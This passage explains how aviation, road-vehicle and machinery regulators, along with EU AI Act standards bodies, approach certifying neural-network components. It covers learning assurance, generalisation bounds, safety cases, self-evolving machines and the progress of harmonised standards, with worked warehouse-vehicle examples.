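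Aviation needs a new way to certify neural networks because its usual method does not work for them. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, then run tests until they have exercised all the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can exercise an entire network. For example, one reading of 5 m uses all six parameters of the warehouse network, and would do so even if the parameters were wrong.

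EASA's answer is *learning assurance*: planned, systematic work that gives enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust. In outline, the developer has to:

1. Define the operating conditions, first for the whole system and then in more detail for the network.
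2. Collect data that represent those conditions, and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the network and state how far its performance on new data could fall below its performance in training.
4. Check that training is stable, for example by changing some of the data or the random starting values.
5. Test the trained network with sensor noise, in bad weather, outside its operating conditions and against inputs chosen to mislead it.
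6. Freeze the network, convert it for the aircraft's computer, and verify that the conversion has not harmed the properties that the tests established.
7. Confirm that the data and tests cover the operating conditions.

Article 15 of the AI Act has no explicit counterpart to step 4. The step is useful because a network that passes its tests may be the lucky result of an unreliable training procedure. Before planning monthly updates, the provider needs to know whether the next training run could produce a much worse network.

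For step 7, EASA wants results for every pair of operating parameters. Ten parameters, such as sun angle and runway width, with five ranges each give 1,125 pairs of ranges but almost 10 million full combinations. Testing pairs would catch the warehouse vehicle's failure with worn brakes and a slow reaction, but could miss a failure that also requires a wet floor.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network and its data. This is a serious gap because every later step in the process depends on that translation.

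### Evidence of generalisation

Step 3 asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data. Let r be the network's error rate on n training examples and R its true error rate in operation. If training selects one of N possible networks, a textbook result states that, with probability of at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ r + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

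Suppose the warehouse network stores each of its six parameters in 16 bits, and an "error" is a speed outside the permitted range. There are then 2^96 possible networks. With 10,000 independent examples and δ = 1%, the true error rate is at most 6 percentage points above the training error. For a network with a million such parameters, the formula gives a limit of more than 2,000 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

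A separate test set gives a much tighter bound because the developer fixes the network before using the test data. The ln N term then drops out, and 10,000 test examples limit the gap to 1.5 percentage points for a network of any size. EASA asks applicants to state bounds and verify them on test data. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect most applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive testing. Both formulas assume that the examples are random draws from the real operating conditions, which is why EASA is strict about defining those conditions.

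Even 1.5 points is far too coarse for a function whose failure could bring down an aircraft. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article in the drone publication 120magl, explains that "extremely improbable" in aviation means less than once in a billion operating hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Conventional software gets approval for such functions largely through a strict development process, which doesn't fit neural networks.

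EASA therefore limits where developers can use these networks. Aviation software is graded from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. At first, EASA will accept networks trained on labelled examples only at grades C and D, and networks trained on unlabelled data only at D. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being part of a larger system does not in itself lower a network's grade.

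Other approaches may eventually make the higher grades attainable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods which found that proofs, monitors and design restrictions each cover only some of what certification requires. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to compensate for a weakly assured network with a strongly assured guard, much like the warehouse vehicle's safety filter.

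### Frozen networks and an unfinished standard

EASA's proposal is also stricter than the AI Act about learning in use. The Act permits it and regulates the feedback loops, whereas the proposal does not allow it in certified systems. Developers would have to retrain offline and release the new version through a controlled change process, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

The proposal does not yet cover reinforcement learning either, so a drone controller that learned by trial and error falls outside the proposed specifications, even if its parameters never change in flight. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning in a draft third issue of the concept paper, published in June, along with systems that act without a person present.

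Engineers also lack a finished industry standard. A joint European and American group is writing one, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it to appear in mid-2026 and to cover only grades C and D. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* still described it as a draft in October.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic objection, which is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It would prefer evidence on measurable properties such as expected error and sensitivity to changes in the input. The objection is reasonable, because a company can document every training step and still produce a network that fails to detect a runway. But no test of the finished network could last 3 billion hours, so the most critical functions will also need evidence about the process.

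The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes. It is a grade D function and the pilot always decides, so it is very different from a learned controller that flies the aircraft.

### Explanations for pilots, engineers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the system produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". Article 13 of the AI Act does not mention timing or level of detail.

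How detailed an explanation should be, and when it should be given, depends on who receives it. Before approval, engineers and the authority need to know how inputs affect outputs and where the network performs badly. In flight, a pilot needs enough information to anticipate and understand the system's next action, early enough to intervene. After an accident, investigators can spend months studying the recorded data. A heat map might help an engineer find a suspicious input but would hardly help a pilot seconds before landing.

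EASA considers explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, which goes further than the "where applicable" in Article 13(3) of the Act. But it accepts that a system may not be fully explainable, in which case the developer has to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects that systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

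On a strict reading, the pilots' position would exclude almost every large vision network. EASA's position seems more workable, because most explanation methods have done poorly as real-time aids. But it depends heavily on the other safeguards, of which the ban on high-criticality uses is the most reliable for now.

### Road vehicles: two sets of rules

Vehicle law requires *type approval*, in which an authority approves a model before the manufacturer may sell it. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out the EU's requirements for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed hubs, and cars that park themselves in suitable car parks.

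A wider set of UN rules is coming. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first international regulation on fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The regulation has not yet been legally adopted, although news reports said it had. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. Members can also decline to apply it. The forum approved a parallel text for countries that belong to a different vehicle treaty, such as the United States.

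### The safety case, the audit and the tests

The UN rules are based on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating conditions. For a driverless shuttle, one claim might be that it stops for pedestrians in rain at up to 30 km/h. That claim would depend on smaller ones: the cameras detect the person early enough, the controller commands the brakes, and the brakes work on a wet road. Each needs its own evidence, and an assessor can challenge the weakest one.

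The authority also audits the manufacturer's *safety management system*, the company's procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. A good audit result is weak evidence that this particular shuttle will detect pedestrians, but it makes it more likely that the company will notice and correct any failure to do so.

The third element is testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the parallel text as requiring simulation, track tests and real-world driving, followed by monitoring and reporting after sale. Simulation can cover many rare situations, track tests can stage dangerous ones with dummies, and driving on public roads may reveal situations nobody thought of.

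The EU's 2022 regulation gives an indicative overall risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for ordinary vehicles, but the manufacturer may justify another measure. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate by driving alone. That would take a fleet of 1,000 shuttles nearly three and a half years of driving day and night, so the manufacturer also needs other evidence for the safety case.

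Some older rules are much more concrete. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, specifies when a car has to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in. In its original version, the car must do so if the time left before a collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just sufficient, and the 0.35 s allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m.

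An authority can check this formula on a track in an afternoon, but it covers only one manoeuvre, whereas a safety case can cover every foreseeable situation. The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and assess it. The new UN rules rely more on the safety management system, as Japan's representative told the forum in March (session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs), so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same shuttle. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, sensibly treats the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as final validation of the technology.

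The safety case sets out why the shuttle is safe overall, but not why it braked at a particular moment. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer must describe the system's functions and control strategies to the authority, and the vehicle must record data on its operation. The regulation does not require a reason for each manoeuvre, which is understandable because there may be no driver to read it.

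### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Car makers already use two main safety standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a working camera. A neural network's failure to detect an unusual pedestrian fits ISO 21448 better, but neither standard gives much detail on training data.

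ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both standards to AI components. It covers safety requirements for the component, the collection and maintenance of data, the causes of wrong outputs, testing, monitoring in use, and the argument that the component is safe enough. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

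For the shuttle, the engineer would start with the requirement to stop for pedestrians and calculate from how far away the network must detect them. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, the shuttle needs 12.8 m to stop. The network might therefore have to detect a pedestrian at 20 m in rain, and the training and test data would need enough images of people at that distance in wet, dark clothing. If the shuttle later failed to detect someone, an investigator could trace the failure back through these requirements to the missing images.

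The specification sets no general pass mark for a neural network. It helps a manufacturer build the AI part of the safety case, but following it does not confer type approval.

### Machinery: rules on self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is legally the most advanced of the three. It applies from 20 January 2027, before the Commission has to add the AI Act's requirements to it. Annex III contains its safety requirements, several of which apply specifically to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy.

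Under section 1.2.1 of the annex, which covers control systems, neither a fault nor an error in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation. This sounds stricter than "as resilient as possible", but according to the annex, the state of the art may not always allow manufacturers to meet its objectives in full. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

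For self-evolving machines, the section adds three requirements:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The second requirement partly addresses the European Trade Union Confederation's fear that a forklift accident could leave no record of what failed. But the data serve only to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks for them, so an injured worker cannot demand them under this rule. The annex also does not specify how detailed the data must be. A camera-based vehicle can hardly store every image for a year, so its manufacturer will have to decide which data are enough to reconstruct a decision.

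Autonomous mobile machines must also either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby. Where a machine needs a supervisory function, the supervisor must be able to stop it remotely and receive warnings of dangerous situations, and the machine must not run while that function is off. These supervision rules are more concrete than the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act.

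### Communicating planned actions

Section 1.1.6 requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, for example "what it is going to do and why". This rule on explanation is unusually demanding, whereas Article 13 of the AI Act does not expressly require a system to give reasons for individual actions.

The warehouse vehicle could shine a light on the floor where it is about to turn and display "slowing, person at 2.2 m". The message should come from the measured distance and the speed command, not from a second network that writes plausible text, which may not match what the vehicle does. A wrong announcement could be worse than none, because a worker who reads that the vehicle will turn left might step into its path.

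"Operators" are the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. Someone who only restocks a nearby shelf is not an operator, so this rule does not require the vehicle to give them any information, though a sensible manufacturer would make the signal visible to everyone in the aisle.

### Is a frozen network self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Machines with such systems built in also need this assessment, but it covers only those systems. The requirement applies even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards.

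All this depends on the word "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Read literally, it excludes a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. The annex supports this reading where it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle. But the recitals justify the outside assessment partly by data dependence and opacity, which are also features of a network with fixed parameters.

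The literal reading fits the text better, but it would defeat much of the rules' purpose. Most learned controllers on sale are probably frozen, so their makers would avoid the third-party assessment, the records of decisions and the duty to communicate planned actions. A vehicle with a frozen, built-in network might need no third-party assessment. It would then not be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, nor would the coming AI requirements for machinery apply to it. Until there is an authoritative answer, a manufacturer whose network protects people would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body.

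### The three sectors beside Articles 13 to 15

| | AI Act | Aircraft (EASA's proposals) | Road vehicles | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Article 13) | Output that deployers can interpret | Information suited to the recipient, in detail and timing | Description for the authority and recorded data, but no reason for each manoeuvre | Planned actions, with reasons, for operators |
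| Oversight (Article 14) | People can monitor, override and stop the system | A person oversees and can override | May work without a driver | Supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines |
| Robustness (Article 15) | "As resilient as possible" | Stability, generalisation and adverse-condition tests | Safety case, audit and three kinds of test | Faults and logic errors must not create hazards |
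| Learning in use (Article 15) | Allowed, with control of feedback loops | Not allowed | No separate method in the EU's 2022 rules | Allowed within fixed safety limits |
| Status in December 2026 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Draft | EU rules in force, UN rules awaiting adoption | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

The gaps matter most where a product fits its sector's rules badly. An aircraft maker has no accepted way to get a neural network approved for a highly critical function. Article 13 of the AI Act would require a machine maker to state tested levels of accuracy and robustness in the instructions, but the machinery rules do not, so a logistics company should ask for them in the purchase contract. None of the three sets of rules gives an injured person a right to learn why the machine acted as it did.

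## Standards and conformity assessment

The AI Act applies directly to surgical robots and traffic-light controllers, so their makers will have to demonstrate compliance whether or not a standard exists. As of December 2026, they can follow a harmonised standard for their quality management system (the procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products), but they have to choose and justify their own methods and limits for robustness, transparency and human oversight.

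### What the Commission requested

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), also known as C(2025) 3871, replaced a request from 2023 that predated the final Act. It covers ten subjects. For the four closest to robustness and explanation, it requires the following:

- Transparency: the standards must cover every element of Article 13.
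- Human oversight: they must cover every element of Article 14.
- Accuracy: they must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure metrics. Where justified, they must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system.
- Robustness: they must cover every element of Article 15(4), including faults, backups and feedback loops.

The Commission's standardisation request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform its intended task, with the share of correct answers as only one possible measure. A standard based on this definition should make it harder for a provider to report only that its camera classifies 99% of images correctly when the camera misses one person in five.

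The section on robustness doesn't define robustness, set a minimum level, or name any disturbances to test. But a general rule for all ten subjects requires the standards to include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and which need not include experimental research. A robustness standard could therefore require stress tests but leave out closed-loop proofs, which so far work only for small networks.

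The request refers to a section for specific requirements for sector-specific standards on human oversight, but that section contains no such requirements.

CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies that received the request, had until 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision, to finish work on ten subjects. They did not finish any of them in time.

### One finished standard

| Subject | Document | Latest known status |
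|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted July 2026, in the Official Journal since October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft in circulation by July 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
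| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project begun 4 August 2026 |

EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard became applicable on 14 October, after Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 was published in the Official Journal.

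In a *public enquiry*, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, reached this stage in May 2026. The Slovenian editions of the logging and cybersecurity drafts on iTeh Standards are both dated 1 July 2026, so the cybersecurity draft probably reached public enquiry at about the same time as the logging draft.

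Work on the robustness standard was further along a year ago than the table suggests. An earlier list from Portail Qualité shows that robustness and accuracy originally shared a draft. The comment period on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry in Serbia's register of standards. By July, the draft's number was assigned to a draft on transparency, and Portail Qualité listed neither accuracy nor robustness among the main projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for two separate parts, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness.

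Transparency and oversight, which once shared Part 1 with logging, also moved. In March 2026, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) still described Part 3 as covering both, but by July each had its own part. Providers should therefore check the titles as well as the numbers in older documents. For example, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy testing, but prEN 18229-2 now covers transparency.

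### Will the robustness standard arrive in time?

EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal about a year after its public enquiry began in autumn 2025. If the robustness standard took as long, its enquiry would have to start now for it to be usable on 2 December 2027, when the requirements begin to apply to traffic-light controllers. That would have given the project only four months to produce a draft, although it can presumably reuse parts of the old one.

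The logging standard has a slower timetable, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027, a year after its enquiry began. If the robustness standard also takes a year, and the Commission needs another three months to review and cite it, as it did for EN 18286, the robustness enquiry should have started by September 2026 for makers of traffic-light controllers to have the standard in time. They will probably have to comply without it. Makers of surgical robots are more likely to have it in time, because an enquiry that starts by May 2027 would be early enough for their deadline of 2 August 2028. But they also need time to apply the standard and complete an outside assessment.

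To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft can skip the final vote if the result of the enquiry is positive (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The drafting committee then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts to prepare immediately after the first is published. This could speed up the robustness standard, but the first version could give providers a presumption of conformity even if commenters noticed that it left out an important kind of sensor fault.

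The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the logging standard is forecast to be published. A harmonised standard has to respond to a Commission request, so the Commission will presumably extend or replace this one.

The Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are late, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Guidelines could explain what the Commission expects, but they would not create a presumption of conformity. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may also adopt its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, if the standards bodies have missed their deadline and no suitable standard is likely to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. A product that follows common specifications benefits from the same presumption as one that follows a harmonised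 standard.

### What a certified quality system shows

EN 18286 changes fairly little for a provider that wants to show that a particular controller is robust, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* states that "this standard changes everything."

Under *prEN 18286* (2025), CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft of October 2025, the provider writes down its requirements for the system, including those on robustness, transparency and human oversight. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, testable and free of contradictions. The provider then tests the system against "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures", and chooses the limits itself.

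Suppose two companies make warehouse vehicles. One requires fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 approaches and completes 3,000 test approaches without a failure. The other requires fewer than 1 in 50 and completes 150 without a failure. By the 3/n rule, each has enough evidence for its own limit, and both could have excellent quality management systems. A buyer who saw only the two certificates would not know that the second company's limit was 20 times as high.

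The draft also lists the legal provisions it covers: Article 17 on quality management, Article 72 on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation. The list omits Article 15, so the presumption of conformity does not extend to robustness. Article 17 also requires the quality system to include risk management, and the draft covers this requirement only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9. The standard meant to help providers comply with Article 9 is also unfinished.

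A good quality system still makes other evidence more credible. Under the draft, the provider must be able to link each version of the AI system to its tests and documentation, check the components it buys, and correct the causes of faults. Without a record of which version was tested, the maker of the warehouse vehicle could not prove that it ran the 3,000 approaches with the controller it now sells.

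Some companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these certificates do not replace the quality system required by the Act, because the standard has different goals and definitions.

### Who assesses which system

Under Article 43(2), makers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems, even if there is no standard. Without one, the maker of a traffic-light controller, for example, loses the presumption of conformity but still doesn't need a notified body.

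The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Omnibus, reworded Article 43(3), which applies to products in Section A. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI requirements and the quality management system. For most surgical robots, the assessment requires a notified body. If the body rejects a system because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

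A toy maker may do its own conformity assessment of a toy that contains a high-risk AI system only if it follows both the standards for toys and harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. EN 18286 covers hardly any of these requirements. Unless standards or specifications for the rest are ready by August 2028, the toy maker will need a notified body to assess the toy.

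The lack of a robustness standard can therefore force a toy maker to pay for an outside assessment, but never the maker of a traffic-light controller, even though a faulty controller could send two streams of cars into the same junction. Recital 125 of the Act presents the limited use of outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase, on the grounds that certifiers have more experience with products and that other high-risk systems pose different risks. This argument is reasonable for recruitment software but weak for traffic lights, which can injure people much as products can.

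Of the uses in Annex III, only biometrics, such as face recognition, can require a notified body under the Act. The provider of a biometric system may assess it internally if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If a system falls under both Annex III and a Section A law, the provider follows the procedure for the product. Cars, aircraft and warehouse vehicles are assessed under their own sectors' laws.

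### Finding a competent notified body

A notified body that is good at testing surgical instruments may know little about neural networks. The Omnibus lets bodies already designated under a Section A law also assess AI, if that designation included a check of their independence and knowledge of AI. They must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The recitals describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply to surgical robots. The article itself only sets a deadline for the application, so it is unclear whether a body still waiting for a decision on its application may continue to assess AI. A surgical-robot maker should ask its notified body about this well before 2028.

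The Omnibus also introduced codes that show which systems a body is competent to assess. One set refers to the product laws, and another refers to the technology. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV* includes these codes for technology:

- AIH 0202: systems that process signals and audio.
- AIH 0204: systems that process images and video.
- AIH 0205: "AI systems that learn from their environment", apart from those under AIH 0401.
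- AIH 0401: systems based on emerging technologies that no other code covers, including agentic AI.

For a surgical robot whose controller learned by trial and error and uses camera images, the body would probably need AIH 0204, AIH 0205 and, for medical devices, AIP 0111. The annex does not specify whether "learn from their environment" includes a controller that learned in a simulator and has had fixed parameters since. The present tense suggests a system that still learns in use, but reinforcement learning is the usual name for learning from an environment, and the other codes in the group do not depend on whether learning continues after sale. The broader reading seems better because assessing such a controller requires knowledge of rewards, simulators and closed loops even if its parameters no longer change.

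A controller trained by imitation might fall only under the code for its input, although it too acts in a closed loop. A body that has assessed software for reading X-rays could hold AIH 0204 without having assessed a machine that moves. The provider should check the body's codes and also ask which controllers it has assessed.

### Showing compliance without a standard

Point 7 of Annex IV requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to describe in detail, in the technical documentation, how it has met the Act's technical requirements, and to list the other standards and technical specifications it used. For a learned controller, these could include the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks and suitable parts of the specifications for cars or aircraft. Once the Commission has produced a simplified documentation form, small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly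 larger, may use it, and notified bodies must accept it.

The European drafts are also useful, even though they may change and create no presumption of conformity. The logging draft, for example, counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, which fits the warehouse vehicle's missing echo well. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Six months of logs might not be enough for a surgical robot whose patient develops complications a year later.

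A provider also needs a way to check each requirement. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (December 2025) maps the Act's requirements to verification methods. Its methods for robustness are concrete, but its methods for explanations are less developed because they rely on judging heat maps by their appearance. Even with a complete list of methods, a provider would still need to know what result is good enough.

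### A safety argument for the warehouse vehicle

A *structured safety argument*, such as the safety case for a driverless shuttle, connects the pieces of evidence. For each claim, the provider gives the evidence, explains why it supports the claim, and states what remains doubtful.

Suppose the maker of the warehouse vehicle has added a laser scanner with a conventional stopping rule. The maker's main claim is that the vehicle stays at least 0.5 m from a person who stands still on a dry, level floor.

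| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network never commands a speed that is too high for the measured distance | A proof covers every distance from 1 m upwards, and below 1 m the network commands zero | Stopping-distance proof | Sensor errors above 0.2 m |
| The real vehicle matches the proof's assumptions | The proof depends on the braking, the delay and the sensor error, and engineers can measure all three | Brake and sensor measurements, 3,000 approaches without a failure | Sites unlike the four test warehouses |
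| The vehicle stops if the distance sensor loses the echo | The scanner has its own sensor and does not use the network | Tests with the echo removed, still to be done in dust | Dust could blind both sensors |
| These claims remain true in use | The log reveals worn brakes and sensor drift | Braking at each stop, daily comparison of the two sensors | Sudden changes between checks |

The third row deserves the most attention. In the earlier example, a lost echo made the vehicle come too close in 1 of 50,000 approaches. Even without the scanner, that rate would be well within a limit of 1 in 1,000. But 200 vehicles that run nonstop and each meet a person every ten minutes make 28,800 approaches a day. A vehicle in the fleet would therefore come too close about every two days because of a fault the provider already knows about.

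If the scanner fails to stop the vehicle in 1 of 1,000 such cases, independently of the first sensor, the interval rises to almost five years. But if one lost echo in ten is due to dust thick enough to blind the scanner too, the interval falls to about 17 days. The provider would therefore learn much more from testing both sensors in dust than from another 3,000 approaches in clean air.

An argument like this also shows what to reassess after a change. New brakes affect the second and fourth rows. A retrained network mainly affects the first, though the provider should also repeat the hardware tests. The argument also gives an assessor something specific to challenge. Without it, the assessor might receive a proof, a test report and a sensor data sheet with no explanation of how they fit together.

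The weakness is that the company that wants to sell the vehicle writes the argument, which may be persuasive and still omit a hazard, such as a person walking towards the vehicle. People outside the design team should therefore try to refute each row, and the provider should keep their objections and its replies in the file. This matters most for systems that providers assess themselves, since nobody else has to examine the argument before sale.

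### Should private bodies decide what is safe enough?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and experts join their AI committee through national standards bodies. Because their standards can create a presumption of conformity, critics object that unelected experts could in effect decide how often a surgical robot may fail.

The standards are voluntary, but providers have strong reasons to follow them. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and Helsing, and call harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. Toy makers who want to assess their own products must by law apply standards or common specifications.

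Drafting the standards has also been contentious. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, was concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. Its complaint against the Commission led to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

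Defenders of the system point to public control, since the Commission writes the request and reviews each finished standard before citing it. Its representatives also observe the committee's meetings but do not take part in the drafting. The committee includes groups outside industry, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Access to the texts has also improved. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which readers often have to buy.

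These are good answers to the complaint about procedure, although skipping the final vote weakens them. They are less convincing on who decides what is safe enough. The Commission can check that the standard deals with faults and feedback loops, but it cannot check whether 1 failure in 1,000 is acceptable, because neither its request nor Article 15 sets a level of robustness.

The standards bodies might not set these limits either. EN 18286's enquiry draft leaves them to the provider, and the planned accuracy standard is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. If the robustness standard is equally general, it is unlikely to specify a failure rate for surgical robots. Each manufacturer would then set its own limit, and the critics' concern about private bodies making this decision would apply to manufacturers rather than standards bodies.

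Public authorities could set at least some of these limits and leave the test methods to engineers. The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles already does this with its indicative limit on deaths. The Commission could do something similar for traffic-light controllers through common specifications.
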